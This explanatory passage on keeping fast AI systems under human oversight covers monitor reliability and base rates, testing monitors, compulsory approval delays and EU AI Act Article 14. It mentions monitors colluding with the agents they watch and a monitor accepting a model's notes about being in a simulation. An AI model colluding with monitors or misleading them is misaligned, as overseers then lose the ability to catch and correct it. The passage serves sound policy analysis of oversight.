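People then have to trust the monitors, and the numbers show how much. Suppose that 100 of Anthropic's transcripts each week contained something seriously dangerous, and that the monitors flagged 95 of them among the 100,000. A person who read 50 flags at random would come across a dangerous one about every 21 weeks:

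50 × 95 ÷ 100,000 = 0.0475 a week

Anthropic's reviewers do better than this if the automated filter picks their 50 well, so the outcome depends almost entirely on that filter, which is another AI. Pistillo and colleagues warn that monitors may share the blind spots of the agents they watch, or even collude with them. A monitor can also fail without colluding, as Anthropic's did when it accepted as true Claude Mythos 5's notes about being in a simulation.

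Checking a monitor is much easier than doing its job. People can plant known flaws, count how many the monitor catches, and spend weeks studying the results, because no attack is under way. Apollo has run such tests on monitoring systems from Anthropic and OpenAI. But developers release new models every few months, and a monitor that reliably catches one model's mistakes may miss the next one's, so testing has to continue for as long as new models come out.

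This reply does succeed against the simplest version of the oversight premise, in which an unaided person tries to follow a machine that thinks thousands of times faster. But people who could not trust the first AI still need a reason to trust the second, and its speed does not give them one.

### Making the AI wait

The most direct remedy is to forbid the AI to proceed until a person approves. Its speed then gives it no head start over its overseers, because it can't act during the review. However, at *k* = 200, its owner loses 33 hours' worth of work during a ten-minute review.

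Hendrik Luuk simulated trial and error with and without compulsory delays for authorisation. The table compares how long his agents took in each case, which gives some idea of how much such delays slow them down.

| Setting | Regular agent | Superintelligent agent |
|---|---|---|
| Digital | 1.6 times as long | 4.9 times as long |
| Physical | 1.2 times as long | 1.9 times as long |

The delays slowed the superintelligent agent proportionally more than the regular agent. In the digital setting, the regular agent lost more time, 56 units against 41, but the superintelligent agent would otherwise have finished in 10.5 units, so its delay was about four times as long as the task itself.

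Luuk sees this as a reason to control AI through authorisation instead of limiting its intelligence. The inference is reasonable, since requiring approval would most slow the systems that people have most reason to fear. But a developer with the best AI would also gain the most by removing that requirement. A company that waited for approval while its rivals did not would lose most of its advantage, so the rule would have to bind everyone, and somebody would have to check that they complied.

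Waiting for human authorisation also adds little safety if the person approves everything, because the delay only gives others a little longer to notice a problem. The simulation does not test this, as its authorisations are simply delays.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used in hiring, lending and running critical infrastructure. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for anomalies, stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much, and interpret its output. They must also be able to ignore or reverse that output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that halts it in a safe state.

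Those duties correspond fairly well to the four steps. Article 14 contains a form of required authorisation. When an AI identifies someone remotely from their face or body, two competent people must usually confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it.

The article does not mention speed or set a maximum response time, and it does not expressly require that people be able to stop a system before the harm is irreversible. A regulator could try to read such a requirement into the word "effectively", or into the rule that oversight measures match the system's risks and autonomy, and argue that a stop button is not effective if nobody can reach it in time. A developer could answer that the button itself works. Mitchell and colleagues complain more generally that oversight rules list what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether they realistically can.

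Whether Article 14 applies also depends on what a system is for, not how fast it thinks. An AI doing research inside the company that built it would not normally count as high-risk, even at *k* = 10,000, although Pistillo and colleagues consider that the most dangerous place for oversight to fail. They propose that AI companies report three delays to governments: from an agent's action to the monitor's flag, from the flag to a person's review, and from the review to a remedy. A legislature could cap the total, but it would first have to decide how many hours are too many, and that number would fall as *k* rose.
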